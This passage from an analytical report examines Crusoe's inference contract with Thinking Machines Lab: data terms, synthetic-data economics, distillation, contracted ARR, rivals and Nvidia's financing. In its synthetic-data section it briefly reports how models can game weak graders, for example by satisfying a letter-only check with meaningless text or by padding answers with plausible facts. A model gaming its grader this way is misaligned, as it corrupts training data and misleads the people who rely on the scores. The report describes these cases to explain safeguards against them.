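Under its standard terms, Crusoe promises to use customer data only to provide the service or as the customer instructs, and not for its other products. Customer data appears to include uploaded model weights as well as prompts and answers. However, Crusoe may examine this data while investigating a possible breach of its usage policy, and may use subcontractors. The terms also forbid customers from processing health information covered by HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, so the lab would need a special agreement to send a hospital's patient data to the Crusoe cluster.

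The simplest precaution is to run unreleased models elsewhere and use Crusoe for models whose weights are already public. Models fine-tuned by the lab's customers would still need protection, since they may contain valuable knowledge even when the original model is public. Dedicated servers separate the lab's traffic from that of other Crusoe customers, but some people with access to the machines may still be able to read it.

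### Batch inference and synthetic data

The batch inference that Crusoe and the lab are considering for synthetic data is only an announced intention, with no contract, price or date.

To make synthetic data, an operator has a model generate one or more answers to each of a large set of tasks. Software then removes bad answers and duplicates, and the rest become training examples. The software might check an answer by running tests on code, comparing it with a known solution, or using another model to grade it.

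The lab's experiment with a model that avoids the letter "e" is a small example. Training took 96 steps, and the whole process finished in about 27 minutes. The scoring code gave an answer 10 points if it contained no "e" and zero if it did, and the threshold was 10. The instructions were to write natural, grammatical text, but the code checked only for the letter, so a meaningless answer without an "e" would also have received full marks.

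Filtering can greatly increase the amount of inference needed. If a fraction p of answers passes, producing N good examples of L tokens each takes this many output tokens:

N × L / p

For instance, generating a million good examples of 2,000 tokens each would take 8 billion tokens if 25% of attempts pass. Harder tasks need more attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 16 independent attempts have a 56% chance of producing at least one good answer.

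This work is cheaper if nobody is waiting for the results. The operator can collect requests into very large batches, group those that begin with the same text so they can share a cache, and run them at night, when there are fewer live users. It can also pause the work during a sudden peak in demand. Doubleword, a company that mainly sells batch inference, charges $3.00 per million output tokens for GLM 5.2 in real time and $1.50 in batch. It also halves the price of GLM 5.3, from $4.40 to $2.20, for customers willing to wait up to 24 hours. These discounts suggest that waiting has considerable value to the provider, although prices don't directly show costs.

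At the GLM 5.3 batch price, the 8 billion tokens in the example would cost $17,600, not counting input tokens. A job a thousand times larger would cost $17.6 million, more than a quarter of the annual Crusoe fee. Batch work would therefore be a major addition to the contract only if the lab generated data on a very large scale.

The existing cluster might handle some of this work. If the lab pays for reserved GPUs, using them during quiet hours would add little to its bill, and it would need an extension only for work that didn't fit. If it pays by the token, it would need a lower batch price to benefit. Using Inkling-Small, which the lab recommends for generating synthetic data, would further reduce the computing required. Two B200s can hold its 4-bit weights with about 197 GB to spare, so an eight-GPU server could hold four copies.

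### How synthetic data differs from distillation

Distillation trains one model, called the student, to imitate another, called the teacher. People sometimes use the word for any training on another model's answers. The lab did this when it began Inkling's post-training with data from Kimi K2.5. In a narrower sense, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text.

Suppose the teacher is completing the sentence "The meeting is on" and gives "Monday" a 60% probability and "Tuesday" 40%. A synthetic example contains only the word it picked, perhaps "Monday". Training on that text reduces:

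−log S(Monday)

S is the student's probability for the word. Distillation instead reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities across every possible next token v:

Σ T(v) × log(T(v) / S(v))

T is the teacher's probability. The student learns that "Tuesday" was also likely, so it gets more information from the same sentence. But this method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and this simple form works only if both models divide text into the same tokens.

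The two methods can also require different response times. In one form of distillation, the student writes text during training and the teacher immediately evaluates it, so a 24-hour wait would stop the training run. The lab can generate synthetic text in advance, filter it, and use it to train several models, which makes this method much better suited to Crusoe's proposed batch service.

### When synthetic data helps

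The lab has found synthetic data useful, but mostly in combination with other training. Training on the Kimi examples gave Inkling a starting point and used a small fraction of its post-training compute. Most of that compute went to reinforcement learning on tasks made by people and software, and Inkling's reasoning scores rose steadily during this stage. For Inkling 2 Small, the lab improved its synthetic coding data and trained the model on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. The new model scored much higher, but the lab changed every stage of training, so it is unclear how much the better data contributed.

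Synthetic data can do harm when the filter rewards the wrong thing. While training Inkling, the lab used a model to grade answers against a checklist, and found that a model could score well by including many plausible facts, some of which might match. It added a second grader that searched the web and penalised false claims. For Inkling 2 Small, the lab checked whether code passed its tests and, for many of the problems, also had a grader assess the model's approach. The same weaknesses in a batch job's filter could let through bad examples, possibly millions before anyone noticed.

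A filter can also make the data too easy. If 50% of attempts at easy tasks pass but only 5% of attempts at hard ones do, equal numbers of attempts will produce ten times as many easy examples. The lab can correct this by making more attempts at hard tasks or limiting the number of examples from each task. It also has to check for variety, since a million correct answers are of little use if nearly all follow the same pattern.

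A model trained on another model's output can also pick up that model's faults. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, so Inkling might have learned to avoid politically sensitive subjects. The software company Cognition tested Inkling for propaganda and censorship, and the lab says Inkling strongly tended to resist censorship. This suggests that a small amount of data from another model need not determine the final model's behaviour, though the lab also trained Inkling specifically to answer politically sensitive questions.

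The lab said in July that its next model would use only its own post-training data, according to The Indian Express. If it keeps to that policy, Inkling would be the natural choice for generating examples at Crusoe. GLM could still supply data for customers' fine-tuned models, and GLM 5.2's MIT licence doesn't prohibit that use.

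## What does the contract do for Crusoe, and how firm is the revenue?

The Thinking Machines Lab contract is small by Crusoe's standards, but it probably accounts for most of the company's announced inference revenue. It also gives Crusoe's newest business a well-known AI lab as a customer. Neither side has published the terms that determine how much Crusoe will earn from the contract and for how long.

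### Data centres, GPUs and tokens

Lochmiller told The Wall Street Journal that Crusoe sells data centres, GPUs and tokens, as ServerNews reported. These are three separate businesses.

| | Data centres | GPUs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | A building with power and cooling | Working chips and a network | Answers from a model |
| Who supplies the chips | The tenant | Crusoe | Crusoe |
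| Usual commitment | About 15 years | None, or six months to three years | None, or a custom contract |
| Example | Oracle in Abilene | Jane Street | Thinking Machines Lab |

Data centres are by far the largest of the three. In June, Crusoe (2026) listed five campuses under contract to large cloud companies, four in Texas and one in Missouri. Oracle rents the first Abilene campus, installs Nvidia chips there and sells the computing to OpenAI. Long leases like this one bring steady income, but the buildings are expensive. According to Sacra, the Abilene project's financing includes $9.6 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl.

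Crusoe can earn far more revenue per megawatt if it also supplies the chips and runs the models. Sacra expected Abilene to bring Crusoe about $250 million in 2026, with more than 700 megawatts running by December. If capacity averaged half that over the year, the forecast works out to roughly $0.7 million per megawatt. Thinking Machines Lab's fee comes to about $36 million per megawatt, assuming a cluster of 1,000 GPUs that draws 1.8 megawatts. This comparison overstates the contract's advantage, because Crusoe has to buy the chips for the lab and shares Abilene with partners.

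Albergotti reports that neoclouds move into services for the better margins, but Crusoe has not published its own. At the likely market price of $5.75 per GPU-hour, 1,000 B200s without services would rent for about $50 million a year, which leaves $15 million of the lab's fee for running the models. If the engineers for that work cost $5 million, Crusoe would earn about $10 million more than it would from the chips alone. This is only an illustration, since the cluster size is an estimate.

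Crusoe's cheap energy hardly affects this calculation. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the servers would use about $1.1 million of electricity a year, less than 2% of the fee. Crusoe's ability to find power quickly is more valuable, because chips can't earn revenue until they have electricity.

### Competing with its own customers

Menard told Albergotti that companies run customised models mainly for control. If a business depends on a closed model, its product can break when the developer changes something without warning. But customised open models usually start out weaker than the best closed ones, so they need careful tuning, which many start-ups would rather pay someone else to do.

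Every company that makes this choice may buy less from OpenAI, which Albergotti calls perhaps Crusoe's most important partner, but he thinks the market is growing fast enough for both. OpenAI has limited means of retaliating at the existing Abilene buildings, because Oracle is the tenant, but it has more influence over future projects. Crusoe had hoped to expand Abilene with Oracle and OpenAI, but they signed with other developers and Crusoe leased the additional buildings to Microsoft, according to TechSpot. Nothing suggests that they went elsewhere because of Crusoe's inference business.

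Crusoe also competes with other customers. Microsoft rents data centres from Crusoe and has a rival cloud. Converge Digest's *Crusoe hits 10B valuation to build gigawatt scale AI data centers* lists Fireworks and Together AI among Crusoe's cloud customers, and both sell inference on open models. If Crusoe undercuts their token prices, it could lose them as GPU customers.

ServerNews, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that Crusoe's board was at times unhappy with the strategy of running so many businesses and that directors suggested narrowing it. Lochmiller answers that selling all three products shows Crusoe how demand is changing, which helps it build better data centres. The Spark sites are a fair example, since Crusoe is designing them around the needs of its own inference customers. Still, a large data-centre business could compete with the cloud division for money and management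 time.

### What contracted ARR measures

When Crusoe announced the deal, it said its managed inference business had passed $100 million in contracted annual recurring revenue (ARR). ARR is the yearly value of income a company expects to repeat. Contracted ARR also includes customers who have signed but not started paying. No accounting standard defines contracted ARR, so each company decides what to count.

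The measure can be far from earned revenue. In a hypothetical example, a customer signs a three-year contract in September 2026 at a full rate of $65 million a year. Service starts on 1 December, and the customer pays half the full rate for the first six months.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contracted ARR in September 2026 | $65 million |
| Annualised revenue in December 2026 | $32.5 million |
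| Revenue earned in 2026 | $2.7 million |
| Revenue earned in 2027 | $51.5 million |
| Total contract value | $178.8 million |

All five figures describe the same contract. Thinking Machines Lab had apparently moved into production before the announcement, so the gap may be smaller in its case. Crusoe has not said how much of the $100 million it was already receiving.

Crusoe also has not said what it counts as a commitment. Companies can report either a guaranteed minimum payment or a customer's expected spending as contracted ARR.

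CoreWeave, a publicly traded rival neocloud, has to disclose more than Crusoe. At the end of 2025 it had $66.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, about 13 times its 2025 revenue of $5.13 billion, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025* (2026). It made a net loss of $1.17 billion that year. Even real contracts can therefore take many years and a lot of borrowing to produce a profit.

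Crusoe's own figures have a similar gap. It claims more than $140 billion in total contracted value and over 6 gigawatts of contracted capacity, but only 1 gigawatt was operating in September, according to CNA's *AI infrastructure provider Crusoe valued at $30.9 billion in latest funding round*. Sacra cites a February post in which Crusoe put the contract value added in 2025 at about 17 times the previous year's. Cloud ARR grew to 2.5 times its earlier level in the same period. Long data-centre leases raise total contract value without adding to cloud ARR.

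Large customers also change their plans. Crusoe stopped work on a Wyoming campus at a customer's request. Crusoe has since announced that Google bought a site there, which appears to be the same campus. If so, Crusoe found a buyer but lost the long-term income that a tenant would have provided.

### How much depends on one customer

If the $100 million includes the lab's whole fee, one customer accounts for up to 65% of it. The share would be half if the total were actually $130 million. Without the lab, Crusoe might have had as little as $35 million in contracted inference ARR ten months after it launched the service.

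Losing the lab would matter much less for Crusoe as a whole. Hemmadi (2025), in *Crusoe seeks US$1B at US$10B valuation for more data centres*, relays a report that Crusoe had revenue of $250 million in 2024 and projected $2.2 billion for 2026. The lab's fee would be about 3% of that projection, which is more than a year old and may be badly out of date.

The greater risk is that Crusoe buys hardware for a customer who soon leaves. Assuming each eight-GPU server costs $500,000, including its share of the network, 125 servers would cost $62.5 million. A one-year contract would just about repay that, before staff, buildings and interest. Crusoe would make its profit from whoever used the chips afterwards.

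If the lab left, Crusoe could easily find another user for the chips at autumn 2026 prices. Renting the same 1,000 B200s to others at $5.75 an hour would bring in about $50 million a year, so Crusoe would lose mainly the extra charge for running the models. At $3 an hour, the chips would earn only $26 million. The lab is most likely to leave or demand a discount when rental prices are low, which is when its departure would cost Crusoe most.

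A multiyear contract with a minimum payment would protect Crusoe against this, as long as the lab could pay. Thinking Machines Lab still relies heavily on investors' money. If the funding round it was discussing in September closes, the lab could easily afford $65 million a year. If the round fails, the lab might cut its computing bills, although it would probably give up expensive training runs before it stopped serving paying customers.

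Inference companies often depend on a few buyers. Newcomer's *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status* notes that Fireworks in particular has relied on the coding company Cursor. Crusoe's figure would be more reassuring if the next $100 million came from ten or twenty customers.

### Jane Street, Perplexity and the funding round

Bloomberg reported that Jane Street, a trading firm, would pay Crusoe about $13 billion over five years for GPU clusters and other infrastructure to train and run its models. That averages about $2.6 billion a year, 40 times the lab's fee. Neither company had confirmed the terms when Bloomberg published the report, and the kind and number of GPUs are unknown.

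Jane Street also looks like a safer customer. It has large trading profits and has separately committed about $6 billion to CoreWeave, so it is used to buying computing in bulk. But because its contract with Crusoe is mainly for GPU clusters, it shows that Crusoe can sell chips to a demanding buyer and provides little evidence of whether customers want Crusoe to run their models.

Crusoe's agreement with Perplexity is more like its agreement with Thinking Machines Lab. Perplexity will train models on Crusoe's GB300 systems and serve them through managed inference, according to ServerNews. Nate Kupp, a Perplexity vice-president, cited access to GB300s as a reason for the deal, which suggests that the chips mattered at least as much as Crusoe's software. Perplexity is a large customer of Amazon's cloud and has agreements with CoreWeave and Microsoft, so it could move work elsewhere if it were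 dissatisfied with Crusoe.

Crusoe will also be a Perplexity customer, with subscriptions for its 1,800 employees. Without the financial terms, outsiders can't tell how much of Perplexity's spending is on inference, or whether the $100 million includes any of it.

Crusoe's September funding round valued it at $30.9 billion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025) reported a valuation of just over $10 billion eleven months earlier. The lab's fee is far too small to explain the increase. Jane Street's contract and the data-centre leases are much more likely explanations.

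Inference could still affect how investors see Crusoe. In July, investors valued Fireworks at about 17.5 times its annualised revenue. At the same multiple, $100 million of inference revenue would be worth $1.75 billion, or nearly 6% of Crusoe's valuation. That multiple is generous to Crusoe, because contracted ARR is a weaker measure than revenue a company is already receiving. *Crusoe Eyes IPO as AI Infrastructure Providers Seek More Capital* (Ticong, 2026) reported in August that Crusoe had held early talks with banks about selling shares to the public. That gives Crusoe good reason to advertise a fast-growing software business. A listing would force it to publish audited revenue, and probably to disclose any customer that supplied a large share of it.

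### How Crusoe compares with its rivals

Several specialist inference companies are much larger than Crusoe in this market.

| Company | Reported figure | Date in 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Over $1 billion | July | Annualised revenue |
| Baseten | About $600 million | May | ARR |
| Modal | Over $300 million | May | ARR |
| Crusoe, managed inference only | Over $100 million | September | Contracted ARR |

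The Fireworks figure comes from SVDaily's *Fireworks Explodes With $1.5 Billion Round* (2026), and the Baseten and Modal figures come from Newcomer. All the figures originated with the companies or unnamed sources. They cover somewhat different products, since Fireworks and Baseten also sell training and Modal sells infrastructure for AI agents.

The gap has probably widened since. Baseten says its annualised revenue has tripled since its June funding round, but it declined to give the amount, according to PYMNTS's *AI Inference Startup Baseten Raises $3 Billion* (2026). If that revenue was about $600 million in June, it would now be near $1.8 billion. Baseten's new funding valued it at up to $30 billion, almost as much as Crusoe. Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026) reported that Fireworks was seeking a valuation of $30 billion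 to $40 billion in October.

Fireworks said it served more than 40 trillion tokens a day on revenue of just over $1 billion a year, which is about 7 cents per million tokens even if all the revenue came from inference. Crusoe's cheapest GLM 5.3 tokens, those for input already in the cache, cost almost four times as much. Fireworks' traffic must consist largely of cached input and smaller models, or its big customers must get steep discounts. A customer as large as Thinking Machines Lab will know this when it negotiates a renewal.

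Crusoe's main advantage over these rivals is that it owns its chips. Baseten, Fireworks and Modal lease theirs, according to Newcomer, and some investors doubt they can make good margins that way. Baseten works across 18 cloud providers, as Verdict's *Baseten secures $1.5bn in Series F funding for AI inference platform* reports, and its suppliers had announced steep price increases for October. Crusoe doesn't pay another cloud company's profit margin or face such increases on hardware it already has. If rental prices fall, owning chips becomes a disadvantage, because its rivals can lease more cheaply when their contracts end while Crusoe still has to recover what it paid.

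Newcomer also points out that inference companies offer similar products, so customers may switch to the cheapest, though specially tuned models like the lab's are harder to move.

### An outside view of Crusoe's cloud

SemiAnalysis tested Crusoe's cloud for ClusterMAX 2.0, its rating of GPU providers, and gave it Gold. It said Crusoe performed strongly in every category, with minor gaps, and generally won deals on competitive prices. The detailed review, which appears to date from late 2025, is much less favorable than the grade.

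The testers repeatedly ran into driver errors, and shared file systems disconnected at random. They judged Crusoe's new system for scheduling research jobs basically unusable for a lab with more than about ten researchers. Customers' accounts of reliability were mixed. Users who had tested clusters in Iceland before March 2025 described frequent network faults, and Crusoe had to clean dust and debris from 20,000 fibre ends.

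SemiAnalysis also wrote that many of Crusoe's best engineers were leaving and that the company had too many middle managers, and that new features were arriving very slowly as a result. It warned that the rating could drop to Silver and that Crusoe seemed to be turning from a cloud provider into a data-centre developer. These warnings support the board's concern about breadth, and the departures matter for a contract whose main selling point is the attention of skilled engineers.

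The review covers rented clusters, not managed inference. Crusoe operates the servers, so Thinking Machines Lab doesn't have to deal with the scheduling software, but driver and network faults could still interrupt the lab's service. Crusoe has also had about a year to fix the problems. The deals with Jane Street, Perplexity and the lab suggest that careful buyers were satisfied with what they saw, or needed chips badly enough to accept some faults.

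SemiAnalysis has since invested in Crusoe, as Dina reported in September. The investment came after the review, so it doesn't cast doubt on the earlier rating, but readers should treat later ratings with more caution.

The only published reliability figure for Spark sites comes from Sacra, which reports that the expanded Nevada installation was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, or about 41 hours of downtime. Converge Digest gives 99.98% for Crusoe Cloud as a whole, or about one hour of downtime over the same period. If the lab's Spark units perform like those in Nevada, Crusoe would need spare capacity at a second site to promise much better availability. If the SLA includes credits for downtime, poor reliability would directly reduce the revenue.

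### Nvidia's position on both sides

Nvidia makes the B200s in the lab's cluster and has invested in both Crusoe and Thinking Machines Lab. It has backed Crusoe in at least three funding rounds since 2024, including the one in September, and was discussing supplying about half of the lab's next round. It has also invested in Crusoe's competitors Fireworks, Baseten and CoreWeave.

Sacra explains that Nvidia supports so many cloud companies because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are among its largest customers, are also developing their own chips. A strong group of independent clouds gives Nvidia other buyers, and those clouds get early access to its newest chips in return.

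Critics call this kind of financing circular because Nvidia invests in an AI lab, the lab pays a cloud company, and the cloud company buys Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports a sale and Crusoe reports contracted ARR, and both look like evidence of strong demand even though some of the money came from Nvidia. If Nvidia stopped investing, the lab might spend less, and part of that demand would disappear. The sums are large enough for this to matter, since half of a $5 billion round would cover the Crusoe fee for 38 years.

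The usual reply is that this is more than a sale on paper, because people use the computing that serves Inkling and GLM. Crusoe could also rent the same chips to another customer if the lab stopped using them. Nvidia is only one of many investors in each company, and its stake in Crusoe hasn't stopped Crusoe from buying from Nvidia's main competitor, as SemiAnalysis noted when Crusoe deployed AMD's MI355X chips.

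That reply answers only part of the objection. People can use a service heavily because investors subsidize it, so heavy use doesn't prove that they would pay its full cost. The best evidence would be Thinking Machines Lab's income from its own customers, which the lab has not published. If Tinker and the lab's other products earned more than the lab spends on inference, customer revenue would cover the Crusoe contract. It would also help to know how the cluster's work is split between paying customers and the lab's own research.

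A minimum payment would make Crusoe's revenue more certain but worse evidence of demand, because the lab would owe the money even for idle servers. Charges based on actual use would show more about demand, but Crusoe would have less security.

The circular explanation seems fairly weak for this contract. A thousand B200s is a tiny order for Nvidia, rental prices suggest that other customers wanted the same chips, and the lab needed to serve models it had already released. The concern applies much more strongly to the gigawatt of Nvidia machines that the lab plans to deploy, which it can't afford without outside money. If the lab renews at the market price in September 2027, that would be good evidence that it values Crusoe's service, because by then it should have its first Vera Rubin systems and a year of experience with Crusoe.
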